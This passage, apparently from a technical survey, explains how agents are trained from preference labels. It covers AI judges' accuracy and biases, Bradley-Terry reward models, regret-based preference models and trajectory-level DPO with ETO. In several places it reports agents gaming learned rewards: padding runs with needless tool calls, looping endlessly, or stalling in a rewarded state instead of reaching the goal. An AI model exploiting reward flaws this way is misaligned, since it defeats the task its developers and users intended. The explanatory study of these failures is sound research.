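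Wang and colleagues tested general language models, models trained to compare answers, and scalar reward models, which give each run a single number. The table shows five of the 21 systems. The average covers seven categories, four of which are types of planning. Guessing would score 50%.

| Judge | Average | Hardest planning tasks | Error recovery | Unsafe requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Plus | 70.0% | 68.8% | 73.8% | 55.9% |
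| Inf-ORM 70B (scalar) | 69.2% | 65.0% | 69.8% | 58.5% |
| GPT-5 | 68.5% | 45.8% | 69.4% | 84.8% |
| Qwen3-30B Instruct | 66.8% | 64.7% | 74.9% | 40.7% |
| Skywork V2 8B (scalar) | 66.5% | 61.4% | 75.4% | 56.9% |

The highest average was only 70%, and no judge was best in every category. GPT-5 led on unsafe requests but did no better than chance on the hardest planning tasks. The scalar reward models scored between 49% and 59% on unsafe requests. That category has only 51 pairs, so any score there could be off by ten points or more. GPT-5's lead over the scalar models is too large to be due to chance, but its lead of about six points over the next-best judge could be. Newer models have replaced GPT-5, and *AgentHorizon* suggests they would do better.

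Accuracy also fell with length. It was fairly stable below 4,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), but beyond 32,000 several judges did worse than chance. Judges that compare two runs declined most sharply, probably because they have twice as much to read. The longest category averages about 13,000 tokens per pair, so very few pairs can exceed 32,000, and scores above that length are imprecise.

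Wang and colleagues also looked at what the judges got wrong, and found four recurring patterns:

- **Needless tool calls.** Judges often preferred an agent that used irrelevant tools over one that simply answered the question. Wang and colleagues call this effort bias.
- **Blind retries.** When a tool call failed, judges gave credit for trying again, even if the agent repeated exactly the same call.
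- **Outdated plans.** When the user changed the request partway through, weaker judges still favoured the run that completed the original plan.
- **Weak refusals.** Judges preferred "I lack the tools" to a refusal on safety grounds. They also overlooked a harmful final step if many helpful ones came before it.

An agent trained on such labels could learn to pad its runs. The laptop agent, for instance, might list the folder sizes five times before deleting anything. *BabelJudge* (2026) defines a similar trajectory-length bias, a preference for longer runs whose extra steps add nothing. Judges can also make the opposite error and mark down useful exploration. *AgentProcessBench* (2026) found that judges tend to label single steps positively, but also have trouble telling harmless exploration from mistakes.

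A judge with 70% accuracy can still be useful. In a separate test of tool use, Wang and colleagues had an agent produce four runs for each task and used a judge to select one. Taking the first run scored 48.7, letting Qwen-Plus choose scored 55.1, and always choosing correctly would have scored 61.5. Qwen-Plus achieved about half of the possible gain. The judge with the lowest accuracy on Plan-RewardBench, at 51%, barely raised the score.

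### Should a judge compare runs or score them separately?

Judges that compare runs can have position bias, a tendency to favour a run because of its place in the prompt. The usual remedy is to ask the judge twice, with the order reversed the second time. Plan-RewardBench averages the two results, and *ArenaRL* (2026) combines scores from both orders.

Tu and colleagues had GPT-4o mini label pairs of runs while a simulated robot arm learned to press a button. Its labels agreed with the task's reward function only 58.2% of the time, partly because both runs usually missed the button in different ways. Discarding pairs for which the model's verdict changed raised agreement to 64.8%. They then had the model write out an imaginary run better than the one it preferred, and used this as an extra positive example. Agreement rose to 72.3% as the arm improved.

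Comparing replies introduces some biases that reversing their order does not remove. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) took pairs of chatbot replies and rewrote the losing reply to sound more assertive, elaborate or flattering without changing its content. This changed the verdict in about 35% of cases when the judge compared the replies, but in only 9% when it scored them separately. When two replies were equally good, judges that compared them declared a tie in at most 7% of cases, while judges that scored them separately gave them equal scores in at least 85%.

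In *Ordinal Credit Assignment* (2026), by contrast, two AI judges evaluated runs of a simulated landing craft, and both were more accurate when they compared or ranked the runs than when they scored each one. The stronger judge gave most runs either a very low or a very high score, so about half the pairs tied and provided no preference. Separate scoring also needs a standard that works across all tasks, which is one reason *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026) uses a pairwise judge to train its MOSAIC agents.

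These findings are compatible because ties were correct in Tripathi and colleagues' test, where the replies were equally good, but hid real differences in the landing task. Comparison is therefore more useful when small differences between runs matter, and riskier when the differences are mostly in style. Tripathi and colleagues tested older open models on chat replies, so the size of the effect may differ for agents. Comparing every pair among eight runs also takes 28 judgements, while scoring them individually takes eight. *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges* (2026) offers a possible compromise by training a judge on contrasting pairs and then using it to score one item at a time.

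### Training on imperfect labels

Developers already train agents on AI judges' verdicts. *ParaAgent* (2026), for example, uses a judge that agreed with people on 81% to 89% of verdicts, depending on the question. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) investigated how much judges' errors matter by training the same phone-operating agent four times, changing only the source of the reward.

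| Source of reward | Agreement with people | Precision | Agent's best success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome check | 94.6% | 98.6% | 54.6% |
| GPT-5-mini judge | 92.2% | 86.9% | 45.4% |
| GPT-5.2 judge | 88.8% | 93.7% | 42.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL judge | 88.8% | 80.2% | 39.9% |

The agent trained on the outcome check did best by a wide margin. However, the same check was used to measure the final success rates, which gave that agent an advantage wherever the check and people disagreed. The check was also much better than those in *AgentRewardBench*, since it passed 87% of the runs that people considered successful.

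The GPT-5.2 and Qwen judges were equally accurate, but GPT-5.2 rejected more good runs and Qwen accepted more bad ones. The agent trained with GPT-5.2 did slightly better, which suggests that rewarding bad runs does more harm than missing good ones. The evidence is weak because the two agents tied on the full set of tasks when the researchers compared them at the end of training instead of at their best.

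Requiring several judges to agree can reduce the number of bad runs accepted. With six judging methods based on GPT-5-mini, requiring five votes instead of three raised precision from 90.0% to 95.1% but lowered the share of good runs accepted from 93.3% to 67.4%. Requiring more votes helps less when the judges share a weakness, as they may with side effects like the deleted photos.

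## Learning a reward function from compared trajectories

A preference label ranks two trajectories that the agent has already produced. Reinforcement learning needs a reward for every step of every new trajectory, and people cannot label them all. Developers therefore usually fit a reward model to a modest set of labels and use it to score everything else the agent does. Christiano and colleagues, whose 2017 method became the standard, asked people about less than 1% of their agents' interactions with the environment.

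### From step scores to choices

A reward model r̂ gives each step a score. Adding the scores over a segment σ gives its estimated return:

$$\hat R(\sigma)=\sum_t \hat r(o_t,a_t)$$

Here oₜ is the observation and aₜ the action at step t. Checking such scores against labels requires a rule that turns two returns into the probability that a person prefers one segment. The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, provides one. Each option has a positive strength w, and option 1 beats option 2 with probability w₁/(w₁ + w₂). Since returns can be negative, the strength of a segment is the exponential of its return:

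$$P(\sigma^1\succ\sigma^2)=\frac{e^{\hat R(\sigma^1)}}{e^{\hat R(\sigma^1)}+e^{\hat R(\sigma^2)}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\hat R(\sigma^1)-\hat R(\sigma^2))}}$$

The probability that one trajectory is preferred to another depends only on the difference between their returns. It is 0.5 when the returns are equal and 0.953 when the first trajectory's return is three points higher. Elo ratings in chess work in much the same way.

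Suppose a half-trained reward model scores the two laptop runs like this:

| Run | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | List folder sizes: 0.2 | Ask about the photos: 0.5 | Delete caches: 0.8 | 1.5 |
| Negative | List folder sizes: 0.2 | Delete the photos: −0.4 | Report success: 0.7 | 0.5 |

The difference is 1, so the model predicts that the user will prefer the positive run with probability 0.731. Training minimizes the cross-entropy loss, which is large when the model gave a low probability to the choice the person made:

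$$\text{loss}=-\sum\big[\mu_1\log P(\sigma^1\succ\sigma^2)+\mu_2\log P(\sigma^2\succ\sigma^1)\big]$$

The sum runs over all labelled pairs. If the person chose σ¹, then μ₁ is 1 and μ₂ is 0. For a tie, both are one half. The user chose the positive run, so this pair contributes −log 0.731, or 0.313. It would have contributed 1.313 if the user had chosen the other run.

The loss falls at a rate of 1 − 0.731 = 0.269 as the positive run's return rises or the negative run's return falls. If the model keeps a separate score for each kind of step, training on this pair raises the scores for asking about the photos and deleting caches. It lowers the scores for deleting the photos and reporting success by the same amount, although there was nothing wrong with reporting success. The score for listing folder sizes does not change because that step occurs in both runs. To correct the score for reporting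 success, training must include other pairs in which good runs also end with a report.

### When a constant matters

Adding 1 to every score in the table changes the returns to 4.5 and 3.5, and subtracting 1 changes them to −1.5 and −2.5. Either way, the difference is still 1, so the predicted probability and the loss stay the same. In general, adding a constant c to every step's score adds c times the segment's length to its return, which cancels in the difference when the two segments have the same length.

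The constant does not cancel when the runs differ in length. Suppose the negative run had three more steps, each scoring 0. Its return would still be 0.5, but adding 1 to every step would raise the positive run's return to 4.5 and the negative run's to 6.5. The predicted probability would fall from 0.731 to 0.119, so a label on this pair helps determine the constant.

Many datasets contain only segments of equal length, but the agent later trained on the reward can decide when to stop. The labels then don't determine the constant added to every step's score, although the agent's behaviour depends on it. With the scores in the table, the laptop agent earns 0.2 each time it lists the folder sizes and could go on listing them forever. If 1 is subtracted from every score, every step in the table has a negative score, and the agent does best by stopping at once. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues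 (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, give the example of an agent that loses one point per step until it reaches a goal. If adding a constant turns the loss into a gain, the best policy is to avoid the goal.

Christiano and colleagues removed endings that depended on the agent's behaviour, because an early ending can reveal information about the task. Their simulated robots received a penalty for falling over instead of having the run cut short, and their Atari agents got no signal that a game had ended. This change also makes the constant added to the learned reward harmless.

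### Training the reward model and the agent together

Their method repeats four steps, all of which go on at the same time:

1. The agent runs in its environment and produces trajectories.
2. The algorithm cuts clips of one to two seconds from them and shows a person two at a time. The person picks one, declares a tie or answers "can't tell", in which case the algorithm discards the pair.
3. The algorithm fits the reward model to the labels collected so far.
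4. Reinforcement learning trains the agent to increase the rewards that the model predicts.

The first clips come from an untrained agent. People label clips quickly at first and more slowly later, which gives the reward model a reasonable start and leaves some labels for behaviour that appears only after the agent has improved.

The reward model is an ensemble, usually of three neural networks. Each network trains on its own random sample of the labels, and the algorithm rescales and averages their outputs. The algorithm also uses the ensemble to choose which clips to show the person. It draws ten times as many candidate pairs as it needs, predicts the person's choice with each network, and keeps the pairs on which the predictions vary most. If the three networks give probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 that the person will prefer the first clip, at least one prediction will be badly wrong,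 so the person's answer will probably be more informative than if all three had given 0.7.

Disagreement between the networks only roughly predicts how useful an answer will be. The networks could disagree about a pair that the person also cannot judge, or about behaviour that the agent will soon abandon. Zhang and colleagues note in their 2019 survey that the ideal query would have the highest expected information gain, which is harder to calculate.

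People sometimes press the wrong key, even when one clip is obviously better. The Bradley-Terry model makes such slips almost impossible for large differences, so a single one can distort the fit. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, which changes the predicted probability to

$$P'=0.9\,P+0.05$$

For the laptop pair, this allowance lowers the prediction from 0.731 to 0.708. It has a much larger effect when the returns are ten points apart and the person picks the worse clip. It then reduces the loss from that label from 10 to about 3, and the loss can never go much higher than that.

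### What a few thousand labels achieved

The first test used eight simulated robot tasks with known reward functions, which the researchers hid from the agent and used to measure its performance. With 700 human labels per task, the agents nearly matched ones trained on the true reward. With 1,400 labels from a program that always chose the clip with the higher true reward, they did slightly better than agents trained on that reward. Christiano and colleagues suggest that this was because the learned reward assigned credit to behaviour that usually comes before success.

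With 5,500 human labels per game, most of the agents trained on seven Atari games improved substantially, but the one playing Q*bert never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. On the driving game Enduro, the agent trained on human labels did better than one trained on the true score with standard reinforcement learning. An agent driving at random rarely overtakes anyone, so it learned little from the score, whereas people gave it credit for getting closer to the car in front. Each result with human labels comes from a single training run, so small differences between games could be due to chance.

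The method was meant for tasks that have no reward function. The researchers taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips and land upright, using 900 comparisons that took less than an hour. They used another 800 to teach a two-legged robot to run on one leg. The researchers labeled these comparisons themselves, and their evidence of success is video of the robots.

They then removed parts of the method one at a time, using labels from the program:

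- Choosing clips at random was sometimes better than choosing those on which the networks disagreed.
- Comparing single frames instead of clips on the robot tasks made each label much less useful.
- Training the model to predict a clip's true total reward, instead of which clip was better, worked much worse on the robot tasks. The size of the rewards varied a lot there, which made the totals hard to predict. In the Atari games, neither approach was consistently better.
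- Collecting all the labels at the start led to poor and sometimes bizarre behaviour.

In Pong, for example, some agents trained only on early labels learned to avoid losing points but not to win them. They played extremely long volleys that repeated the same sequence of shots. The early labels had captured only part of the true reward. A beginner at Pong mostly misses the ball, so the first clips probably showed many misses and little about how to beat an opponent. Once the agent could return every ball, it was in situations that the labels didn't cover, and the reward model had not learned to score a winning shot higher than another safe return. New labels on those volleys could have corrected this. An agent can exploit the gaps in any fixed reward model, so developers often collect more labels as training goes on.

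### What does a preference measure?

The Bradley-Terry formula needs a score for each segment, and so far that score has been the return. This assumes that people judge a clip only by the rewards inside it. Christiano and colleagues encouraged their labellers to judge this way by telling them, "Only decide on events you actually witness in the clip." But the Enduro labellers rewarded progress towards overtaking before any overtaking had happened.

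Knox and colleagues proposed that people judge decisions, and that the right score is regret, meaning how far the actions in a segment fall short of the best ones available. Let V\*(s) be the highest expected return an agent can get from state s, and Q\*(s, a) the expected return if it takes action a and then acts as well as possible. Then

$$\text{regret}(\sigma)=\sum_t\big[V^*(s_t)-Q^*(s_t,a_t)\big]$$

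and the probability of preferring σ¹ is the same S-shaped function as before, applied to regret(σ²) − regret(σ¹). The difference Q\* − V\* is called the optimal advantage. It is zero for the best action and negative for any other, so regret is the sum of the advantages with the sign reversed.

Suppose the laptop user's true reward is 1 at the final step if 5 GB is free and the photos are intact, and 0 at every other step. One clip shows the agent asking about the photos and another shows it deleting them. Neither clip reaches the end, so both have a return of 0, and the return model predicts that the user is equally likely to choose either. Asking has a regret of 0 because the good ending is still possible, while deleting the photos rules it out and has a regret of 1. The regret model therefore predicts that the user will choose the clip with the question 73% of the time.

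The two models also treat luck differently. A person who buys a lottery ticket and wins gets a high return, even though buying the ticket was a poor decision. The return model predicts that people will prefer the winner's trajectory to that of someone who kept their money, and the regret model predicts the opposite.

Knox and colleagues tested whether the return model or the regret model describes people better by teaching participants a delivery game on a grid. A van earned 50 points at its destination and lost 50 if it hit a sheep, with small penalties for moving and small bonuses for coins. Participants then compared short paths. After removing people who had misunderstood the game, the researchers had 1,812 preferences from 50 participants. The average loss on preferences held out from fitting was 0.69 for guessing, 0.62 for the return model and 0.57 for the regret model. This means the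 return model gave a typical choice a probability of roughly 54%, and the regret model roughly 57%. The regret model fits better, but both models leave much of what people did unexplained.

The choice of model made a larger difference to what the agent learned from small datasets. With roughly 20 to 90 preferences, the regret model led to near-optimal driving more often, although the difference was not statistically significant for the smallest datasets. With 180 or more, both models always led to near-optimal driving. The comparison favored the return model in one respect, because the researchers had collected some of the pairs specifically to help it. Without those pairs, it did worse than driving at random. However, participants knew the exact value of everything on the map, unlike people judging a robot or a language-model agent.

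COACH, a 2017 algorithm that learns from a trainer's running feedback, uses a related idea. According to Zhang and colleagues, it treats the feedback as a measure of how much better an action is than the agent's current behavior. This would explain why trainers praise the same action less as the agent improves.

### Replies to the regret model

The most serious objection is that regret depends on the best possible behaviour, which the person may not know. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, point out that people can be wrong about the environment. Suppose the laptop user prefers the run that deletes the photos because they think the photos are backed up online. If the learner has the correct information that there is no backup, and is designed to treat the user as having it too, it will infer that the user does not care about the photos.

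Marklund and Van Roy suggest scoring a segment by its bootstrapped return, which is the reward inside the segment plus the person's own estimate V of what will follow:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t,a_t)+V(s_T)$$

The learner fits both r and V to the labels, so V captures the user's mistake about the backup, and the reward r can still show that the photos matter. If people's choices follow this model, the recovered reward provably reflects their goals even when their expectations are wrong. The method also recovers a suitable reward from people who judge by return alone, because V can be zero. However, the labels now have to determine two functions instead of one.

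In *SP3O*, Assmus, Zhang and Ying (2026) propose a model that falls between return and regret. It adds an estimate of the reward the agent in the clip would go on to collect if it kept behaving the same way. A person watching a clumsy robot then only has to guess how that robot will continue, without knowing what a perfect one would do.

Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) apply regret to partly finished reasoning in *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models*. An unfinished proof has earned no reward yet, but a reader can still prefer it because it seems to be heading for the right answer. They measure regret as the gap between the best possible result and the result expected from the model that wrote the text. Training on this basis improved results on mathematical reasoning and human preference data, but this does not directly test how people judge agents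 that use tools.

Comparing whole runs avoids much of the dispute. If two runs start in the same state, finish, and involve no chance, the regret model and the return model make identical predictions, because the best possible return from the start is the same for both and neither can earn more reward after it ends. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses whole runs for this reason, but notes that they make it harder to tell which steps deserve credit.

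### What happens if the learner assumes the wrong model?

Most systems still assume that people judge by return, and many of them work well. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) offer an explanation for this in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*. If people judge by regret, a learner that assumes return will fit its step scores to the optimal advantage and treat them as rewards. The best action in every state then has a reward of 0, and all other actions have negative rewards. No policy can total more than 0, and a policy reaches 0 only by taking the best action every time. The mistaken reward therefore leads to the same best behaviour as the true one. It can also be easier to learn from, because each step's reward shows whether the action was right.

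This holds exactly only if the learned advantages are exact. In practice they contain errors, which matter most for loops, where the agent returns to a state it has already visited. If the estimated rewards around some loop add up to more than 0, the agent can circle forever and never finish. If every loop adds up to less than 0, the agent will try to end the run even when it should continue. Knox and colleagues compared training on the learned scores as rewards with taking the highest-scoring action in each state. The two approaches performed differently in 75 of 1,080 simulated runs, and in 73 of those the sign of the best loop's total reward correctly predicted which would do better. Adding steps with zero reward after the end of each run reduced the problem but did not remove it.

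*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) assumes that people judge clips by bootstrapped return, so a clip that ends in a promising position scores highly. A learner that assumes people judge by return alone can mistakenly assign reward to the position itself, and the agent may then prefer staying there to reaching the goal.

The example has three states. The agent usually waits in a common state worth 0, passes through an intermediate state worth −1, and reaches a goal worth a large amount, after which it returns to the common state. Suppose the goal is worth 100 points and the agent needs 100 steps on average to leave the common state. The full cycle then earns about 0.97 points per step. Suppose also that the learned reward gives the intermediate state 5 points instead of −1. Staying there appears to earn 5 points per step, while the full cycle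 appears to earn only 1.03. An agent trained on the learned reward will stay in the intermediate state and lose a point at every step, which is the lowest possible average reward.

An agent trained on a learned reward in 2018 similarly stopped at the top of a ladder in the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*. Climbing the ladder is a step towards a key, but the agent never got the key. Marklund and colleagues attribute this to a reward model that had learned to give high reward for the position itself.

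The two papers differ on whether to subtract the value of the state in which a segment starts. Regret subtracts it, so an agent gets no credit for staying in a promising position without making progress, whereas under bootstrapped return the same agent keeps scoring highly. Whether the standard method is safe in a task with loops therefore depends on whether people give an agent credit for where it already was. The delivery-game data support the view that both the start and the end of a segment affect people's choices, but they come from one game with one group of participants.

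### Rewards that preferences cannot tell apart

Even unlimited labels from perfectly consistent people may fit several reward functions. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out which ones in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, assuming that people judge trajectories by return.

If people compare segments of every length, and their choices follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, the labels determine the reward of every step that can occur. For example, people can compare a single step with an empty segment, whose return is 0. If they prefer asking about the photos to the empty segment 62% of the time, the reward for asking must be about 0.5. The earlier point about constants still holds when all the segments have equal length.

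Comparisons of complete runs leave more open. Suppose 0.3 points move from deleting the caches to asking about the photos, so that the positive run's scores become 0.2, 0.8 and 0.5. The total is still 1.5. The general form of this change, called potential shaping, gives every state s a number Φ(s) and adds

$$\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

to the reward for moving from s to s′, where γ is the discount factor. Along a complete run, everything cancels except the value at the start. If all starting states have the same Φ, every return shifts by the same amount and no preference changes. The best policy does not change either, so for training an agent in the same environment this ambiguity is harmless.

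When the environment changes, existing labels provide no information about the reward for events that were impossible during labelling. If an update gives the laptop agent access to the user's online backup, the reward model will still score deleting the backup, but that score is only a guess.

Skalse and colleagues also show that inconsistent answers can be more informative than consistent ones. Someone who always picks the trajectory with the higher return reveals only the order of the returns. If their choices instead follow the Bradley-Terry model, how often they pick each trajectory reveals how far apart the returns are.

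A gamble adapted from Knox and colleagues shows why the distances matter. The agent can take a safe action worth 0, or a gamble with an even chance of losing 10 or winning W. The gamble is worth taking if W is 11 but not if W is 9. In both cases, a person who always picks the higher return prefers winning to playing safe, and playing safe to losing. Under the Bradley-Terry model, people would choose the safe result over the win about once in 60,000 comparisons if W is 11, and once in 8,100 if it is 9. Nobody could detect this difference in a real dataset, especially if people also sometimes press the wrong key.

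If people judged by regret, their choices would easily distinguish the two cases. They would choose the gamble over the safe action about 62% of the time if W is 11 and 38% if W is 9, whether the gamble won or lost. Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited labels based on regret are always enough to identify a reward function with the same optimal policies as the true one. The proof assumes that people approve of a good gamble even after seeing it lose, which many may not do.

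### Getting more from each label

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 Atari labels took about five hours and would cost $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with $25 for computing. But reviewers needed 15 minutes for each desktop recording in *AgentHorizon*, and at that rate 5,500 comparisons of two recordings would take 2,750 hours. Recent work has therefore tried to make each label more useful.

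Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried changing how people answer instead of changing the model. They used the delivery game again and tested three approaches:

- Showing people each path's return or regret moved their choices towards that measure. The resulting labels led to near-optimal driving more often than ordinary labels at almost every dataset size. This is only a proof of concept, because calculating the numbers requires the true reward.
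- Teaching people to work out return or regret for themselves also changed their choices, with ten participants in each group. Labels from people trained on regret produced better agents than ordinary labels did, but labels from people trained on return did comparatively poorly.
- Changing only the wording of the question had a significant effect in some settings and not in others.

When people learned to judge by regret in the delivery game and then labelled a different game, their choices fit the regret model no better than those of untrained people. Training on return did carry over to the new game. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that regret is tiring to work out, and participants reported more trouble concentrating. Regret seems to describe people's natural judgements better than return does, but it may be harder for them to apply deliberately.

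Assmus and colleagues argue that several short comparisons provide more information than one long comparison of the same total length, since each still gives a yes-or-no answer. Christiano and colleagues had also found shorter clips more informative per frame of video, but people took nearly as long to judge very short clips as longer ones because they first had to work out what was going on. The researchers chose the shortest clips for which judging time still grew in proportion to length.

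Assmus and colleagues found in their experiments that segments could be too short or too long. Their formulas suggest that this is because the judgement of a short segment rests more on a guess about what happens next, while a long segment makes their algorithm multiply more of the probability ratios that grow quickly with the number of steps. Their method, which trains the agent without a separate reward model, did better than three alternatives in most tests, and its lead grew with the length of the task.

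It also collects several answers about the same pair and uses the proportion of people who prefer each segment to estimate the difference in score. If seven out of ten people prefer one segment, the estimated difference is 0.85. If eight do, it is 1.39, so a precise estimate needs many answers about the same pair.

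## Training the agent directly on pairs of trajectories

Fitting a reward model and then running reinforcement learning on it requires at least two networks and a steady supply of new runs. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the policy directly on the labelled pairs. It began in 2023 as a method for chatbots, where each pair consists of two single replies, and trajectory-level DPO applies it to pairs of whole runs. The score comes from the policy's own probabilities, so a run scores highly if training has made it much more probable.

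### Deriving the loss

The derivation starts from the usual goal of a high expected return and adds a penalty for moving away from a reference policy π_ref, normally a frozen copy of the agent after imitation training:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}\left[R(\tau)-\beta\log\frac{P(\tau\mid\pi)}{P(\tau\mid\pi_{\text{ref}})}\right]$$

The average of the logarithm is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. The weight β sets the price of moving away. For a given task, the objective is highest when

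$$P(\tau\mid\pi^*)=\frac{1}{Z}\,P(\tau\mid\pi_{\text{ref}})\,e^{R(\tau)/\beta}$$

The best policy therefore multiplies the reference policy's probability of each run by an amount that grows with the run's return. Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. Suppose the laptop agent can produce only two runs, the positive one with probability 0.2 and a return of 1, and the negative one with probability 0.8 and a return of 0. With β = 1, the best policy produces the positive run 40% of the time. With β = 0.1, it does so more than 99.9% of the time.

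In a real task, Z is a sum over every possible run, and nobody can calculate it. DPO avoids the calculation by solving the equation for the return:

$$R(\tau)=\beta\log\frac{P(\tau\mid\pi^*)}{P(\tau\mid\pi_{\text{ref}})}+\beta\log Z$$

The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two returns. Both runs start from the same task, so they share the same Z, and it cancels. Writing S(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) for the S-shaped function, τ⁺ for the positive run and τ⁻ for the negative one, and putting the policy being trained in place of the best policy, the loss for one pair is

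$$-\log S\left(\beta\log\frac{P(\tau^+\mid\pi)}{P(\tau^+\mid\pi_{\text{ref}})}-\beta\log\frac{P(\tau^-\mid\pi)}{P(\tau^-\mid\pi_{\text{ref}})}\right)$$

This is the cross-entropy loss used for reward models, with the learned return replaced by a log-ratio of probabilities.

For example, let β be 0.1, and let the reference policy give the positive run a log-probability of −12 and the negative run −9. Training begins with a copy of the reference policy, so both ratios are 1, the margin inside the brackets is 0, and the loss is log 2, or 0.693. After some training, the positive run has risen to −10 and the negative run has fallen to −11. The margin is now 0.1 × (2 + 2) = 0.4, and the loss is 0.513. The positive run was about one-twentieth as probable as the negative run at the start and is now about 2.7 times as probable.

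The loss depends only on the gap between the two changes, so it can fall even when the good run becomes less probable. The next section covers this problem. A smaller β allows larger changes. For the model to predict the label with 95% confidence, the gap has to reach about 29 when β is 0.1, but only about 6 when β is 0.5.

### Where the environment cancels

As in the first section, the environment's probabilities cancel in each ratio, leaving only the agent's own choices:

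$$\log\frac{P(\tau\mid\pi)}{P(\tau\mid\pi_{\text{ref}})}=\sum_{t}\log\frac{\pi(a_t\mid h_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t\mid h_t)}$$

The probabilities of any other component that training doesn't change cancel in the same way. *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (Truong, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent with a planner, a tool executor, a verifier that decides whether the evidence is sufficient, and a generator that writes the answer. Training changes only the planner, so only the planner's probabilities remain in the loss.

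With language-model agents, this step is easy to get wrong in code because the record of a run is one text in which the agent's actions alternate with observations, such as folder listings, and the model assigns a probability to every token. Its probability for a folder listing is a prediction about the computer, and that prediction changes during training. If the loss included those tokens, the agent would learn to expect the listings in positive runs and not those in negative runs, which wouldn't help it choose better actions. Developers therefore mask the observations, so the model still reads them but the sum excludes their probabilities.

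Xiong, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning*, point out that some earlier work had not masked tool output and had treated it as text the model had written. They trained agents to solve mathematics problems by writing and running code, and based the labels only on whether the final answer was correct. Compared with imitation training, their masked version raised a 7-billion-parameter Gemma model's score from 77.5% to 83.9% on school-level problems and from 46.1% to 51.2% on competition problems.

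### When one run was luckier

Masking removes the environment from the loss, but it does not remove luck from the labels. The formula for the best policy makes every high-return run more probable, including runs whose return depended on a fortunate response from the environment. No agent can make such responses more frequent. Xiong and colleagues worked out what the derivation leaves behind when the policy has to act one step at a time. Let V(h) be the value of history h, meaning the best expected result from there on after subtracting the penalty. Then

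$$R(\tau)=\beta\sum_t\log\frac{\pi^*(a_t\mid h_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t\mid h_t)}+V(h_0)+\sum_t\big[V(h_{t+1})-\mathbb{E}\,V(h_{t+1})\big]$$

The first term is the score that DPO uses. The second is the same for both runs, so it cancels. The third is the run's total luck, with each bracket measuring how much better the environment's response was than expected. This term is zero, and the DPO loss is exact, when the environment is deterministic, as it is when an agent runs ordinary code.

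Suppose the laptop agent asks about the photos in two runs. In one, the user replies and the agent frees 5 GB. In the other, the user has gone to lunch, and the agent stops without deleting anything. A judge who looks at the results prefers the first run. The question doesn't affect the loss because both runs contain it. But training makes the agent less likely to stop when it gets no reply, even though stopping was the right choice.

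Xiong and colleagues suggest estimating the luck with a separate value network and subtracting the estimate. They did not need this for mathematics and left it for future work. Adding the network would lose much of the simplicity that makes DPO attractive.

### ETO: learning from an agent's own failures

ETO was one of the first methods to apply this loss to whole runs by language-model agents. Song, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Trial and Error*, designed it as a loop:

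1. Imitation training on expert runs produces a base agent.
2. The agent attempts every training task once, and the environment scores each attempt.
3. The algorithm pairs each attempt with the expert's run on the same task. The run with the higher score is the positive one, and pairs with equal scores are discarded.
4. DPO trains the agent on these pairs, with the agent from the start of the round as the reference policy. The new agent then returns to step 2.

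They tested it in three simulated environments. WebShop is a shopping site, ScienceWorld has school science experiments described in text, and ALFWorld has household tasks, also in text. Expert runs take about 5 turns in WebShop, 14 in ScienceWorld and 10 in ALFWorld. "Unseen" tasks differ from the training tasks in an important way; for example, the agent may have to boil lead instead of water. The table gives the average score out of 100 for agents built on Llama-2-7B, a small open model from 2023.

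| Training | WebShop | ScienceWorld, seen | ScienceWorld, unseen | ALFWorld, seen | ALFWorld, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 63.1 | 67.4 | 53.0 | 60.0 | 67.2 |
| Imitation, with the agent's own successes added | 63.6 | 71.6 | 54.3 | 62.9 | 66.4 |
| PPO (reinforcement learning) | 64.2 | 59.4 | 51.7 | 22.1 | 29.1 |
| ETO | 67.4 | 73.8 | 65.0 | 68.6 | 72.4 |

The second row is the most useful comparison, because that agent also practised in the environment but learned only from successful runs. On unseen ScienceWorld tasks, it scored 1.3 points higher than imitation alone, while ETO scored 12 points higher. Failed runs therefore seem to contain information that successful ones lack, although the two methods also differed in their loss and number of training rounds. Song and colleagues also found larger gains on unseen tasks when they repeated the ScienceWorld test with two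 other models.

The loop soon stopped helping. Scores on WebShop and ScienceWorld rose for two rounds and then declined. On ALFWorld only the first round helped, and later rounds left the agent worse than one trained by imitation alone. Every round used the same tasks and expert runs, and Song and colleagues think the agent overfitted to them.

ETO also depended on starting from a competent model. Without any expert runs, the untrained model scored 17.9 on WebShop. Training it on pairs of its own better and worse attempts lowered the score to 12.5, while training it to imitate its own successes raised the score to 48.4. Applying ETO after that imitation raised it to 51.2. When most attempts fail, the better run in a pair is usually still poor, and DPO only trains the model to prefer it to the worse one.

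Training on pairs of single actions instead of pairs of whole runs, with the same settings, reduced the WebShop score from 67.4 to 8.3. Song and colleagues had labeled each action by how its run ended, and they suspect that this labeling caused the drop. Later researchers label single decisions more carefully and compare their results with ETO's.

### Applying the formula at each step

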